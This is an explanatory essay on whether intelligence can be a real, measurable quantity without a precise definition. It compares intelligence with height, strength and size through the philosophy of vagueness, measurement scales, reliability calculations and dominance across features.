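# Is intelligence a real, measurable quantity if it has no precise definition? The comparison with height

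## What it means for a concept to be vague, real and measurable

Intelligence is, roughly, the ability to learn, reason and solve problems. Psychologists have tested people for it for more than a century, and computer scientists now use the word for what they try to build into machines, but neither field has a generally accepted definition. One side of a long dispute argues that a word without a precise definition cannot name a quantity, so talk of more intelligent machines is meaningless. The other side replies that most useful words, including "height", "size" and "strength", lack a precise definition, yet nobody doubts that some people are taller than others.

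Recent writing takes both positions. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, complain that people constantly invoke artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches humans across a broad range of mental work) but rarely define it, and that a definition nobody can measure is hardly a definition. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) argues that intelligence is too unstable a concept to anchor the evaluation of AI, and the psychologist Steven Pinker has dismissed general intelligence as meaningless. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view, that "intelligence" labels something people have observed and do not yet understand well. It compares intelligence to fire. People made fire before they understood combustion,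 and a forest fire burns people who know no chemistry.

The two sides often talk past each other, partly because "not precisely defined" can mean at least four different things.

### Four kinds of imprecision

A word is vague if it has borderline cases, where nothing in its meaning settles whether it applies. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, gives the example of whether a man of 180 cm is tall. Measuring him to the nearest millimetre would not settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes such cases from those where people merely lack information. People may be unable to tell by looking whether a boy is obese, but his mother can calculate his body mass index and, if that leaves doubt, try another test. Doubt about whether a word applies is due to vagueness only if no possible inquiry could resolve it.

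Vague words give rise to an ancient puzzle, the sorites paradox (from the Greek for "heap"), which historians usually credit to Eubulides in the fourth century BC:

1. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap.
2. Taking one grain away from a heap always leaves a heap.
3. One grain does not make a heap.

Each line looks true. But anyone who applies the second line 9,999 times arrives at a heap of one grain, which contradicts the third line. Philosophers disagree about what has gone wrong, though most of them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), think the argument has a flaw, in part because people use these words successfully all the time. The paradox is also less of a problem for measurement than it might seem, because constructing it requires cases already ordered along some dimension, such as grains by number or people by height. An argument that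 "tall" has no sharp boundary therefore depends on heights being ordered. The vague word also still carries information. In Égré's example, someone who hears that Safia is tall can't rule out any particular height, but should now think the greater heights more likely than before.

Underspecification differs from vagueness in that a fuller description can reduce it. If someone asks for the temperature of a room, a thermometer by the window may read 18 degrees while another by the radiator reads 23. Both are right, because the request left open which measurement was wanted, just as "height" leaves open a person's posture and the time of day. Specialists in measurement call the resulting spread "definitional uncertainty". The JCGM, the committee that maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines it as the part of the uncertainty that comes from the finite detail in a quantity's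 definition, and notes that it sets a practical minimum for any measurement of that quantity. Asking for the temperature at the centre of the room, one metre up, at noon would lower that minimum, though some uncertainty would remain, whereas using a better thermometer would not lower it at all. A fuller description does not fix "child" or "tall" in the same way, because a speaker who announces that "child" means anyone under eighteen has changed the word for a special purpose.

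Many-sided words, of which "healthy" is the usual example, depend on several separate features with no agreed weights. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, imagine Bill, whose muscles and bones are in excellent condition and whose heart is mediocre, and compare him with a long line of possible Suzys. Every Suzy has somewhat worse muscles and bones than Bill, but her heart improves by a tiny step from one Suzy to the next, starting below Bill's and ending far above it. The first Suzy is less healthy than Bill and the last is at least as healthy, but there is no clear point at which the verdict changes, so the comparison itself produces a sorites paradox. Vagueness can therefore affect who is healthier than whom, whereas with "tall" it affects who counts as tall but not who is taller than whom.

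Égré lists "intelligent" among the words that leave open both which qualities matter and how to combine them. Adding "in every respect" helps to pick out such words. In an example from slides by Leibniz-ZAS (2015), a linguistics centre in Berlin, it sounds natural to call Anna healthy in every respect, but odd to call her tall in every respect. "Intelligent in every respect" also sounds fine.

People do not even keep their own criteria fixed. Verheyen, White and Égré, in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, asked 60 students whether 132 items belonged to categories such as sports, fish or things to rescue from a burning house, and asked again about a month later. The students changed their answers on 16% of the questions about ordinary categories and 19% of those about improvised ones. Some of this could be a shifting threshold, such as how much effort hiking must take to count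 as a sport. But a statistical model of the answers suggested that 73% of the students had switched criteria on at least one of the six categories, for example by requiring a sport to involve competition one month and physical exertion the next. These rates probably overstate how unstable words are in everyday use, because the researchers chose categories already known to divide people and filled them mainly with borderline items. Answers about clear cases stayed largely the same, and no student changed their answer on whether tennis is a sport.

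Finally, a well-defined quantity can still be measured with error. A bathroom scale might show the same person's weight as 70.8 kg, then 71.3, then 70.9. *Overview and rationale of VIM3* (Ehrlich) gives the standard definition of error as the measured value minus a reference value. If the scale's errors are random, averaging many readings will reduce the error. These errors are no reason to doubt that the person has a weight.

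*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that rival definitions of AGI can give opposite answers for the same system, and that they are not estimates of a single quantity that better tests will eventually find. When a research team claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model, critics and supporters largely agreed about what the model could do but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. Repeating the same tests would not have settled that, just as measuring a man's height to the millimetre does not settle whether he is tall. This does not mean that the model's abilities were unmeasurable.

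### Three senses of "real"

People who say that intelligence is real may only mean that some statements using the word are true. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* notes that over thirty years humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees have won none. "Humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees" is true on any sensible reading of the word, and clear cases like this are enough to make intelligence real in this sense. The concept can still be vague, and it can have many dimensions as long as one side of the comparison is far enough ahead overall.

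A stronger claim is that the word summarises a stable pattern. A consumer price index, for example, condenses thousands of prices into one number, which is useful because many prices tend to move together. The index summarises these price changes but does not cause them. For intelligence, the claim would be that people who do well at one kind of mental work tend to do well at others.

The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam doubt that intelligence is a measurable thing. In *What is intelligent life?*, they describe it as a label for a collection of independent traits, but accept that in humans these traits occur together. A person who speaks a complex language can very likely also plan dinner, because language is a sign of a human and humans are good at planning. We can't similarly infer from a sea otter's use of tools that it can count. If they are right, a single summary of these traits can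 work well within one population and fail outside it, and evidence from people does not automatically apply to animals or machines.

The strongest claim is that "intelligence" names something in the person or the machine that causes the good performance. *The concept of validity*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, argues that a test is a valid measure of an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in the scores. Unlike the price index, a thermometer meets this condition, because the warmth of the water makes the mercury rise.

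Psychologists noticed long ago that people easily mistake a summary of observations for a cause. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) objected that theorists of behaviour were using several terms for unobserved quantities as if they were interchangeable. They proposed reserving "intervening variable" for a shorthand that only summarises observations, and "hypothetical construct" for an entity or process that a theorist supposes to exist beyond them. Critics of intelligence testing have often objected to reification, which is treating a statistical summary as a thing or a cause without further evidence. Desmond and Haslam make a similar point with phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought was in everything that burns. Having a word for it did not guarantee that it existed.

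The strongest claim is that a single cause lies behind the scores. Showing that there is no such cause would refute only that claim, and the Nobel Prize count does not establish it. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* is careful up to a point, since it applies the word "intelligence" to capabilities and leaves the inner processes open. It also says that "something about human brains" makes the achievements possible, which is surely true, but that something could be one property or many.

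### Scales and correlation

Even a real quantity may support only some kinds of arithmetic. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the standard classification of measurement scales in a 1946 article in *Science*, according to Penn State's *Attribute Measurement Scales*. Three of his scale types are relevant here.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. On a scale of mineral hardness, for example, a higher number marks a harder mineral, but the gap between 3 and 4 need not equal the gap between 7 and 8. Any other numbers that keep the same order would work equally well. On an interval scale, differences also have meaning. The step from 10 to 20 °C equals the step from 20 to 30 °C, and the two steps are still equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. But 20 °C is not "twice as hot" as 10 °C, because the zero point of each scale is a convention, and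 in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. A ratio scale has a zero that means "none", so ratios have meaning too. A plank of 180 cm is twice as long as one of 90 cm, whether they are measured in centimetres or inches.

Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, give the general rule in terms of permitted rescalings. If *u* is one correct set of numbers for a quantity, then so is:

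- on an ordinal scale, any strictly increasing transformation of *u*;
- on an interval scale, *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive;
- on a ratio scale, *au*, where *a* is positive.

A statement about the quantity has meaning only if it stays true under every permitted rescaling.

Many-sided concepts raise a further difficulty, because their features may be measured on different types of scale. Suppose health depends on lung capacity, measured in litres, and on pain, which a patient can only rank. To get one overall number, a doctor must either discard information by reducing the litres to ranks or invent information by turning the pain ranks into amounts. Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya which shows that no method of combining such mixed features can satisfy all of a set of plausible conditions. They think the theorem relies on too strict a view of measurement and that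 overall comparisons are still possible, but they offer no general method for making them.

Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using Stevens's scheme to decide which statistics a researcher may compute. The scheme is still a good guard against empty claims, as its treatment of test scores shows. The version of Stevens's table reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists raw scores under the ordinal scale and standard scores, with a question mark, under the interval scale.

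A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that describes how closely two measurements go together across a group. To compute the usual kind, the product-moment correlation, take each person's distance from the average on each measurement and divide it by the standard deviation, which is the typical size of such distances. Then multiply each person's two results together and average the products. For example, if three people have heights of 160, 170 and 180 cm and weights of 60, 80 and 70 kg, the correlation is 0.5, which means that the taller people tend to be heavier, with exceptions. A correlation of +1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 that they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 that they have no straight-line tendency either way. A rank-order correlation uses only the order of the people, so it suits ordinal scales. It is also 0.5 for these three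 people, and would still be 0.5 if the heaviest person weighed 140 kg, but the product-moment correlation would then fall to about 0.11. Neither kind of correlation explains why two measurements go together. One may cause the other, or something else may affect both.

### Four questions to ask of a concept

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued that when no outside standard fully defines the quality a psychological test is meant to measure, researchers have to investigate what accounts for people's performance on the test. Four questions make that task more concrete, and they apply to height or temperature as well as to intelligence.

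When different ways of measuring a concept agree, that is some evidence that they measure the same quantity. For example, a spring scale and a beam balance work on different principles but put people in the same order of weight. If two supposed measures of a concept barely correlate, the word may refer to two different things. Agreement is weaker evidence when the methods share a design, because they may also share an error.

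A ranking should be stable when the measurement is repeated on another day and, if the concept has many parts, when the weights given to those parts change within reason. For example, a ranking of cities by quality of life can get a new leader when its compiler decides that rents matter more than parks. A ranking of people may be stable at the top and bottom but change in the middle, so its stability can depend on which two people are compared.

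Leibniz-ZAS contrasts "10 cm taller", which relies on an established system of measurement, with "10 IQ points more intelligent", which relies on units that psychologists had to create. Created units can still be useful. But the step from 100 to 110 equals the step from 120 to 130 only if the scale is at least an interval scale, and printing the scores at equal distances does not make it one. If the steps are not equal, it can still be meaningful to call one person more intelligent than another, but not twice as intelligent.

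Last, does the concept predict or explain anything beyond the measurements that define it? Weight does, since it helps doctors choose the dose of a drug. If a test's scores predicted only the scores on near-copies of itself, they would show little more than that people perform consistently on that sort of test. A score can also predict something without explaining it. For example, it may predict how well someone will do in a job because it summarises many skills the job needs, even if no single cause underlies those skills.

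## Height: a measured quantity with imprecise edges

The comparison between intelligence and height runs two words together. "Tall" is vague, whereas "height" is only underspecified.

"Tall" also depends on what the speaker is comparing. Potts (2025), in *Vagueness and context dependence*, borrows an example from the linguist Barbara Partee. A parent says a two-year-old built a really tall snowman, and someone else says the same of a snowman that fraternity members built. Both can be right, even if the first snowman is much shorter, because each speaker has in mind a different group of snowmen, which linguists call the comparison class. Naming the class settles some doubts, but even "tall for an adult man in Scotland" has borderline cases.

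### Where "tall" stops

The sorites paradox applies to "tall" as easily as to "heap". Its second premise becomes "a man one millimetre shorter than a tall man is also tall". If we start with a man of 200 cm and apply this premise 500 times, we have to call a man of 150 cm tall. Most philosophers who write about vagueness think this premise is at fault, but they disagree about what is wrong with it.

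Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, think that some exact height, perhaps 183.4 cm, divides tall men from the rest, and that nobody can find out what it is. Williamson holds that the boundary depends on how all speakers are disposed to use the word. Nobody could collect all those dispositions or work out how they fix the boundary, so a person who correctly calls a 183.5 cm man tall is right only by luck. The view is attractive because it preserves ordinary logic, in which "he is tall" is either true or false of every man. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even its supporters grant that it is hard to believe. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, objects that nobody can explain how "tall" became attached to one exact height. If Scots and New Zealanders use the word differently, then either one country is using it wrongly or each has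 its own exact boundary. The same argument then applies to regions and families, until every speaker has a separate boundary.

Supervaluationists think the meaning of "tall" leaves the boundary open within some range. They count a statement as true only if it holds for every boundary in that range. Suppose the acceptable boundaries run from 175 to 190 cm. Then "he is tall" is true of a man of 195 cm, false of a man of 165 cm, and neither true nor false of a man of 182 cm. "He is either tall or not tall" is still true of all three, because it holds for every acceptable boundary. The one-millimetre premise is false, because every boundary separates some pair of neighbouring heights, although no single pair is separated by every boundary. Critics find it odd that a cut-off should exist when no height is the cut-off. They also ask where the range of acceptable boundaries begins, since a sharp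 edge at 175 cm is no easier to believe in than a sharp edge to "tall".

Other philosophers say that truth comes in degrees. For example, "he is tall" might be completely false at 170 cm and completely true at 200 cm, with its truth rising by 1/300 for each millimetre in between. In a logic that Jan Łukasiewicz devised, "if A then B" falls short of complete truth by however much A is truer than B. Each one-millimetre step, such as "if he is tall at 190 cm, then he is tall at 189.9 cm", is then 299/300 true, which would explain why it seems acceptable. Over 300 steps, these shortfalls add up to the whole difference between truth and falsehood.

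The difficulty is explaining what a degree of truth is, and why a man of 185 cm should get 0.5 rather than 0.6. The rules for combining degrees can also give strange results. In the best-known version, "A and B" is as true as the less true of its parts. If John and James are both 185 cm, "John is tall and James is not" is half true, although they are the same height.

Hampton reports that Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee proposed one way to give the numbers a meaning, which is to measure how far a man counts as tall by the share of acceptable boundaries he exceeds. If those boundaries are spread evenly from 170 to 180 cm, a man of 172 cm exceeds a fifth of them and gets 0.2. This works for "tall" because all the boundaries lie along a scale of centimetres. Hampton points out that "fruit" has no such scale on which to place tomatoes, olives and pumpkins.

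Which of these theories is right matters little for measurement, since all of them, like the paradox itself, depend on heights already being ordered. So defending intelligence by pointing out that "tall" is vague too shows only that a vague word can describe positions on a well-ordered scale, and leaves open whether "intelligent" does.

### How people judge borderline cases

To defend his own model, Hampton draws on psychological studies of how people use vague words. He analysed judgements about 482 items in 17 categories. The data contained ratings of how typical each item was of its category and separate yes-or-no answers about whether it belonged. As typicality rose, the share of people answering yes rose along a smooth S-shaped curve.

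A smooth curve across many people could still come from individuals who each draw a sharp boundary. If 60% of people call chess a sport, perhaps six in ten firmly believe it, or perhaps everyone is unsure and says yes six times out of ten. McCloskey and Glucksberg, who had collected the judgements in the 1970s, tested this by asking the same people again a few weeks later. People changed their answers, more often on the borderline items, but they disagreed with their own earlier answers less than they disagreed with one another. Both explanations seem partly right.

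In Hampton's model, people compare each item with a threshold on a single underlying scale, and the threshold varies somewhat between people and occasions. His example is the notes on a piano. Nobody calls the lowest notes high, more and more people call the notes high through the middle of the keyboard, and everyone calls the notes near the top high. If people instead rate *how* high each note is, their ratings keep rising to the last key. Both kinds of answer depend on the note's frequency, which an instrument can measure. For "tall", the underlying scale is height. For "bird" or "fruit", Hampton thinks it is similarity to a typical example, which no instrument measures, and he admits that nobody yet has a theory that would put it on an interval scale.

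Two of his results show how much this difference matters. In an experiment with two colleagues, people classified pairs of colours from near the boundary between blue and purple. Their answers contradicted the order of the colours only 8 times in nearly 6,000 trials. In an unpublished study of borderline members of an everyday category, by contrast, people's verdicts on two items judged together were practically independent. Calling a man of 180 cm tall commits a person to calling a man of 185 cm tall, but calling an olive a fruit doesn't commit them to any verdict on a pumpkin. If "intelligent" works like "fruit" in the middle of its range, the comparison with "tall" is weaker than it seems.

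People's judgements about who is tall do not settle whether "tall" has an exact but unknown boundary, as epistemicists believe. Bonini and colleagues found in 1999 that people leave a gap between the greatest height they call "not tall" and the smallest height they call "tall". But people leave a similar gap for "above average height", which has an exact boundary they don't know. An epistemicist would expect this similarity, though Hampton considers it weak evidence because the two judgements differ in many other ways. In a later study, he let people call an item an intermediate case and asked them why. Their reasons divided evenly between ignorance, ambiguity and a lack of precision in the category. An epistemicist could reply that people can be ignorant of a boundary without realising it.

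### Turning a person into a number

"Height" needs a procedure more than a theory. The US national health survey uses one from the CDC's *Anthropometry Procedures Manual* (2021), a guide from the federal public health agency. The instrument is a stadiometer, an upright board with a sliding headpiece, and staff check it against a rod 100 cm long. The examination then goes as follows:

1. The person takes off their shoes and removes any hair ornaments, buns or braids from the top of the head. If someone refuses, the examiner measures the heel or the hairpiece with a small ruler and the software corrects the result.
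2. The person stands against the board with heels together, toes pointing outwards at about 60 degrees, and weight evenly on both feet. The back of the head, the shoulder blades, the buttocks and the heels should all touch the board.
3. The examiner tilts the head, if necessary, until a line from the ear canal to the lower edge of the eye socket is parallel to the floor.
4. The examiner lowers the headpiece firmly enough to compress the hair.
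5. The person stands as tall as possible, takes a deep breath and holds it. This straightens the spine and makes the reading easier to reproduce.
6. The recorder captures the reading to the nearest millimetre.

Each step specifies something the word "height" leaves open, but some people do not fit the procedure. A person with a curved spine may be unable to touch the board at all four points, so the examiner takes the best reading possible and the recorder marks it "not straight".

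Other researchers settle the same points differently. The Measurement Toolkit's *Simple measures*, an online guide to body measurement, instructs measurers to have people stand with their feet slightly apart. Lahner, Kassier and Veldman (2016), in *Estimation of true height*, had 900 South African students stand with their feet together while one fieldworker pushed upwards on the bone behind each ear. For students with braids or weaves, the fieldworkers slid a knitting needle through the hair to find the top of the skull. The paper calls height measured with this upward push "stretch stature" and regards it as the gold standard for true height. But nothing about the human body makes its stretched height truer than its relaxed height. Researchers stretched people to get repeatable readings, and they could have measured relaxed height instead without being wrong about how tall anyone was.

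### How far the readings differ

People lose about a centimetre of height over the day, because the discs between the vertebrae lose water while a person is upright and reabsorb it overnight. Chaparro, Pinilla and colleagues, in *Diurnal Variation of Height in a Colombian Young Adult Population*, recorded an average loss of 9.4 mm over the day, 60% of it between six and ten in the morning. Trained runners in *Diurnal Variation in Physiological and Immune Responses to Endurance Sport* were on average 1.46 cm taller in a morning trial than in an evening one. The losses in the Colombian study had a standard deviation of only about 3 mm, so people shrink by broadly similar amounts. If a researcher measures everyone at the same hour, the daily loss hardly affects who is taller than whom.

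Lying down adds a similar amount. According to CDC guidance on growth charts, children in US survey data are about 0.8 cm longer lying down than standing. Doctors in the United States switch from lying to standing measurements, and to a different chart, when a child turns two. The change in measurement can alter how the child ranks against others of the same age, although the change of chart has other effects too. The difference is less clear in adults. In *Energy Expenditure as a Function of Activity Level After Spinal Cord Injury*, lying and standing measurements of 20 people without injuries differed by 0.66% on average, or about 1.1 cm for someone 170 cm tall, but the difference was not statistically significant.

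Height readings also depend on who takes them. *Parental measurement of height in growth hormone–treated children in the hospital setting* compares readings taken by a researcher and by the children's parents, each using a portable stadiometer, with those from an electronic one. The researcher's readings were 0.21 cm too low on average and the parents' 0.30 cm too low, with standard deviations of 0.52 and 0.62 cm. Both sets of readings still had a correlation of 0.9998 with the electronic ones. The correlation is so high partly because the children's heights varied widely, with a standard deviation of nearly 22 cm, and partly because a constant error doesn't affect it, so it would have been the same if every reading had been 10 cm too low.

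Ordinary clinics measure height less accurately. StatPearls, a reference work for clinicians, cites a trial in US primary care in which only 30% of height measurements came within 0.5 cm of a trained measurer's result. If those errors followed a normal curve centred on zero, their standard deviation would be about 1.3 cm. The Measurement Toolkit tells researchers to measure standing height again if two readings of the same person differ by more than 1 cm.

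Researchers sometimes have to estimate height from another body measurement, for example when a person cannot stand. The Toolkit cites a correlation of 0.989 between height and arm-span, the distance between the fingertips of outstretched arms, but Lahner and colleagues found only 0.887 among their students. Arm-span exceeded height by an average of 7.4 cm in Black African men, 2.7 cm in white men and 0.1 cm in white women, so a formula that works for one group can be badly wrong for another. Lahner and colleagues could discover this because they had also measured the students' height directly. Psychologists have no direct measurement of intelligence to check a test against.

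### What a centimetre of error does to a ranking

To see how much harm this imprecision does, suppose that true heights have a standard deviation of 7 cm and that measurement adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Both figures are realistic. Heights in the six groups of students that Lahner and colleagues measured, sorted by sex and race, had standard deviations between 5.9 and 6.8 cm, and an error of 1 cm is between those found in careful studies and those found in ordinary clinics.

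The reliability of a measurement is the share of the variance in the readings that comes from real differences between people. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the real differences contribute 7² = 49 and the errors contribute 1² = 1:

reliability = 49 / (49 + 1) = 49/50 = 0.98

This is also the correlation one would expect between two separate rounds of measurement on the same people.

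Reliability describes a whole group, and a particular comparison can be much less secure. Take two people whose true heights differ by 0.5 cm. Each reading has its own error, and the difference between two independent errors has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41 cm. The readings come out in the wrong order if the errors differ by more than 0.5 cm in the wrong direction. That is only 0.35 standard deviations, and a normal curve has about 36% of its area beyond that point. The same calculation for larger gaps gives:

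| True difference in height | Chance that one pair of readings puts them in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 36% |
| 1 cm | 24% |
| 2 cm | 8% |
| 5 cm | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 15 cm | less than 1 in 10²⁵ |

For two people picked at random from the whole group, the chance is about 4.5%. The first row is therefore not a good reason to conclude that height can't be measured, but a ranking of people who differ by half a centimetre is unreliable.

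Averaging reduces random errors. With four readings of each person, the chance of misordering the pair in the first row falls from 36% to 24%. But averaging does not correct for a procedure that treats the two people differently. Suppose a nurse always measures the taller person in the evening, after a loss of 9.4 mm, and the shorter one on getting up. The shorter person then measures 0.44 cm taller on average, and a single pair of readings gets their order wrong about 62% of the time. Taking more readings would make the wrong order more likely. The remedy is to measure everyone at the same hour, and specifying that hour is part of defining "height".

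Reliability also depends on who is in the group. If the same nurse with the same stadiometer measured people whose heights had a standard deviation of only 2 cm, the reliability would be 4/5, or 0.8, even though each reading would be just as accurate.

### Why length is a quantity

Even a reliability of 0.98 does not show that height is a quantity in the strict sense. The calculation assumed that a centimetre is the same amount at 150 cm as at 190 cm, because otherwise the variances would mean little. For length, anyone can check this assumption with a set of straight rods and no numbers at all. Putting two rods side by side shows which is longer. Laying rods end to end in a straight line makes a longer one, and a little experimenting establishes some rules:

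- Two rods laid end to end reach equally far whichever of them comes first.
- If rod A is longer than rod B, then A followed by C is longer than B followed by C.
- Rods laid end to end always reach further than any one of them alone.
- Enough copies of a short rod will outreach any long one.

These are empirical facts about rods, and not every property that can be ranked behaves this way. Minerals can be ranked by hardness, but pressing two pieces of quartz together does not produce anything harder than quartz.

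The rules make a unit possible. We can choose a rod, make copies of it, and count how many, laid end to end, match a plank. If the plank is between 17 and 18 rods long, we can measure the remainder with smaller rods, each a tenth as long. A different starting rod gives different numbers, but they all differ from the first set by the same factor, so length has a ratio scale. A carpenter can therefore check that one plank is twice as long as another by matching it with two copies of the shorter one. Equal differences are meaningful too. The rod that fills the gap between heights of 150 and 160 cm also fills the gap between heights of 190 and 200 cm.

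A ranking alone provides none of this. Suppose someone recorded the square of every length, so that rods of 1, 2 and 3 units received the numbers 1, 4 and 9. The order would be the same. But the two shorter rods laid end to end match the longest, and 1 + 4 is not 9. Once people agree that addition represents laying rods end to end, the squared lengths no longer work, and the only choice left is the unit.

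An attribute is a quantity in the strict sense if its amounts add together, so that one amount is a definite multiple of another before anyone assigns numbers. Height qualifies because it is a length. A 100 cm rod is enough to check a stadiometer that will measure a man of 190 cm, provided that the marks above 100 continue in equal steps. A change of posture alters which length the examiner measures, but it doesn't alter how lengths add, so height is still a quantity even though the term "height" is imprecise.

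Nobody has found a similar operation for intelligence. Two people with an IQ of 100 do not become a mind with an IQ of 200 when they work together. A tester can add up correct answers, but equal steps in that total need not be equal steps in intelligence. A questionnaire about height, with questions such as whether people bump their heads on door frames, would have the same problem, but a researcher could still measure height directly with rods. The psychologist Joel Michell has long objected that his colleagues call mental attributes quantities without testing whether they have this additive structure.

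The objection can go too far, because some genuine quantities can't be added the way lengths can be laid end to end. Pouring one litre of oil into another does not double the density, but density is still a ratio-scale quantity because it is mass divided by volume, and masses and volumes do add up. Intelligence might also be shown indirectly to be a quantity, but a reliable ranking of people is not enough to show it. The lack of such a demonstration is the strongest reason to doubt that intelligence is like height.

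## Strength and size: words that bundle several features

Height is a single length, so people can settle most disputes about it with a stadiometer. Replies to critics of the concept of intelligence often mention "strength" and "size" alongside height, but these two words each cover several features, and no instrument measures a person's overall strength. They are therefore a fairer comparison with "intelligence" than height is. If people can use such words to make true and useful comparisons, the lack of an agreed list of the features "intelligence" covers is not enough reason to reject it.

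### Strength as a bundle of correlations

The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, describes concepts as bundles of useful correlations. He was responding to a claim that arguments about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever more capable successors, treat intelligence as a kind of Platonic essence. He replied that intelligence only has to exist in the ordinary, fuzzy way that strength does.

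The claim that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that Tyson would do better with free weights and on a weight machine, would beat her at boxing and wrestling, and has stronger biceps and a stronger grip. Each of these splits into further claims, since the results of grip tests on different days with different devices are separate facts. People rarely list such facts one by one, because they are nearly always true or false together and because the list has no end. Alexander's example of an item nobody would think to include is whether Tyson could lift an alligator faster than Arnold Schwarzenegger while both stood on one foot in the Ozark Mountains.

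But Alexander thinks nobody can say objectively whether Tyson or Schwarzenegger is stronger if Tyson would win a boxing match and Schwarzenegger would lift more, or if one has better biceps and the other a better grip. Calling them equally strong would not help. If they were exactly equal, adding one kilogram to Tyson's best lift would make him the stronger man, but that plainly wouldn't settle the question. Someone with a particular purpose can settle it. For example, a person who needs a piano moved cares about lifting, not punching. But then how much each ability counts depends on the purpose.

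Alexander also says that people should stop talking about strength if arm strength turned out to have no correlation with grip strength, and neither had any correlation with winning fights. On the other hand, he thinks it is a mistake to insist that Tyson is objectively stronger than Schwarzenegger, because the concept is not precise enough for that comparison.

He then treats intelligence the same way. Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler because he is better at arithmetic, riddles, reading and learning how machines work. Whether Einstein was more intelligent than Beethoven may have no answer, since one was better at physics and the other at composing. Alexander argues that the abilities that make up intelligence are about as closely correlated as those that make up strength. As evidence, he compares a correlation of 0.72 between the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American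 university admissions test, with one of 0.76 between the grip strength of people's stronger and weaker hands. The comparison is imperfect because the two hands do exactly the same task, so 0.76 is little evidence of whether people with a strong grip also have strong legs. The two parts of the SAT differ more in content, but both are written tests.

His explanation of why people who are strong in some muscles tend to be strong in others is more useful than the numbers. Illness and old age weaken all of a person's muscles, testosterone and steroids build all of them, and bodybuilders train all of them on purpose. Arm and leg muscles are also similar and part of the same body. None of these causes is "strength". Like a price index, the word usefully summarizes a stable pattern, which in this case has several causes.

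### Machines larger than humans

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a paper released for April Fools' Day, makes a similar point about size. It gives seven mock arguments that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Each copies an objection to machines more intelligent than humans, replacing intelligence with largeness. One is that engineers will never build anything larger than a human because scientists have no complete theory of how the body's tens of thousands of proteins make a person large. Another is that a machine could probably never have the deeper largeness, distinct from physical size, of people who are "larger than life".

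The second of the seven arguments is about definitions. People who predict supersized machines seem to have in mind a threshold they call "human-level largeness", but it is unclear what a machine would have to do to reach it. Reaching it could mean matching the average human's height, volume or weight. Humans differ a great deal in all three, and even for humans there is no single accepted measure of largeness, while the number of possible measures is infinite. The conclusion is that any future machine will be larger than humans on some measures and smaller on others, just as machines are today.

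A container ship is larger than any person, even though there is no accepted measure of overall size and people vary in height, weight and volume. The lack of an agreed way to combine these features therefore doesn't show that nothing can be larger overall than a human. For the same reason, a critic can't dismiss the idea of a machine more intelligent than humans merely by pointing out that intelligence has many parts and no agreed measure.

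The parody refutes only that. It gives no reason to think that anyone will build such a machine, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. It also doesn't answer critics who add a premise about intelligence that would be false of size. They might have evidence, for example, that machines will always be much better than people at some kinds of mental work and much worse at others. The claim that every machine will have such mixed results is false for size, as looking at the features separately shows.

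### Larger on every feature

One thing dominates another if it scores at least as high on every feature and higher on at least one. The figures below are rough but typical. "Volume" means the space inside the outer surface.

| | Height | Weight | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.75 m | 75 kg | 0.075 m³ |
| Washing machine | 0.85 m | 70 kg | 0.3 m³ |
| Car | 1.45 m | 1,300 kg | 8 m³ |
| Lorry | 4 m | 15,000 kg | 60 m³ |

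The lorry dominates the person. Suppose someone scores overall size by multiplying each feature by a positive weight and adding up the results. The lorry's score minus the person's is then

*w*₁(4 − 1.75) + *w*₂(15,000 − 75) + *w*₃(60 − 0.075),

where *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are the weights. Every term is positive, so the lorry comes out larger whatever the weights are. People who disagree completely about how much height matters will still agree about the lorry.

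Dominance depends only on which of two things is higher on each feature, so it does not require units and works even when some features have only an ordinal scale. The doctor who measures lung capacity in litres but can only rank pain can still say that a patient with greater lung capacity and less pain than another is healthier in those two respects together.

The car does not dominate the person, because it is 30 cm shorter. Yet nobody hesitates to call a car larger than a person. If we express each feature as a multiple of the person's, the person scores 1 on everything, while the car scores about 0.83 for height, 17 for weight and 107 for volume. If weight and volume count equally, height has to receive more than 99.7% of the total weighting before the car comes out smaller. Multiples may exaggerate large differences, but height still needs about 95% if we take the logarithm of each multiple,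 which shrinks large differences far more than small ones. The choice of weighting can therefore change the verdict, but only if it gives height a share that nobody would choose.

The washing machine is harder to compare with a person. It is about half as tall, slightly lighter and four times as voluminous. With equal weights it scores 1.8, so it counts as larger. With weights of 70% for height, 20% for mass and 10% for volume, it scores 0.93 and counts as smaller. Both sets of weights seem reasonable, so this case resembles that of Tyson and Schwarzenegger.

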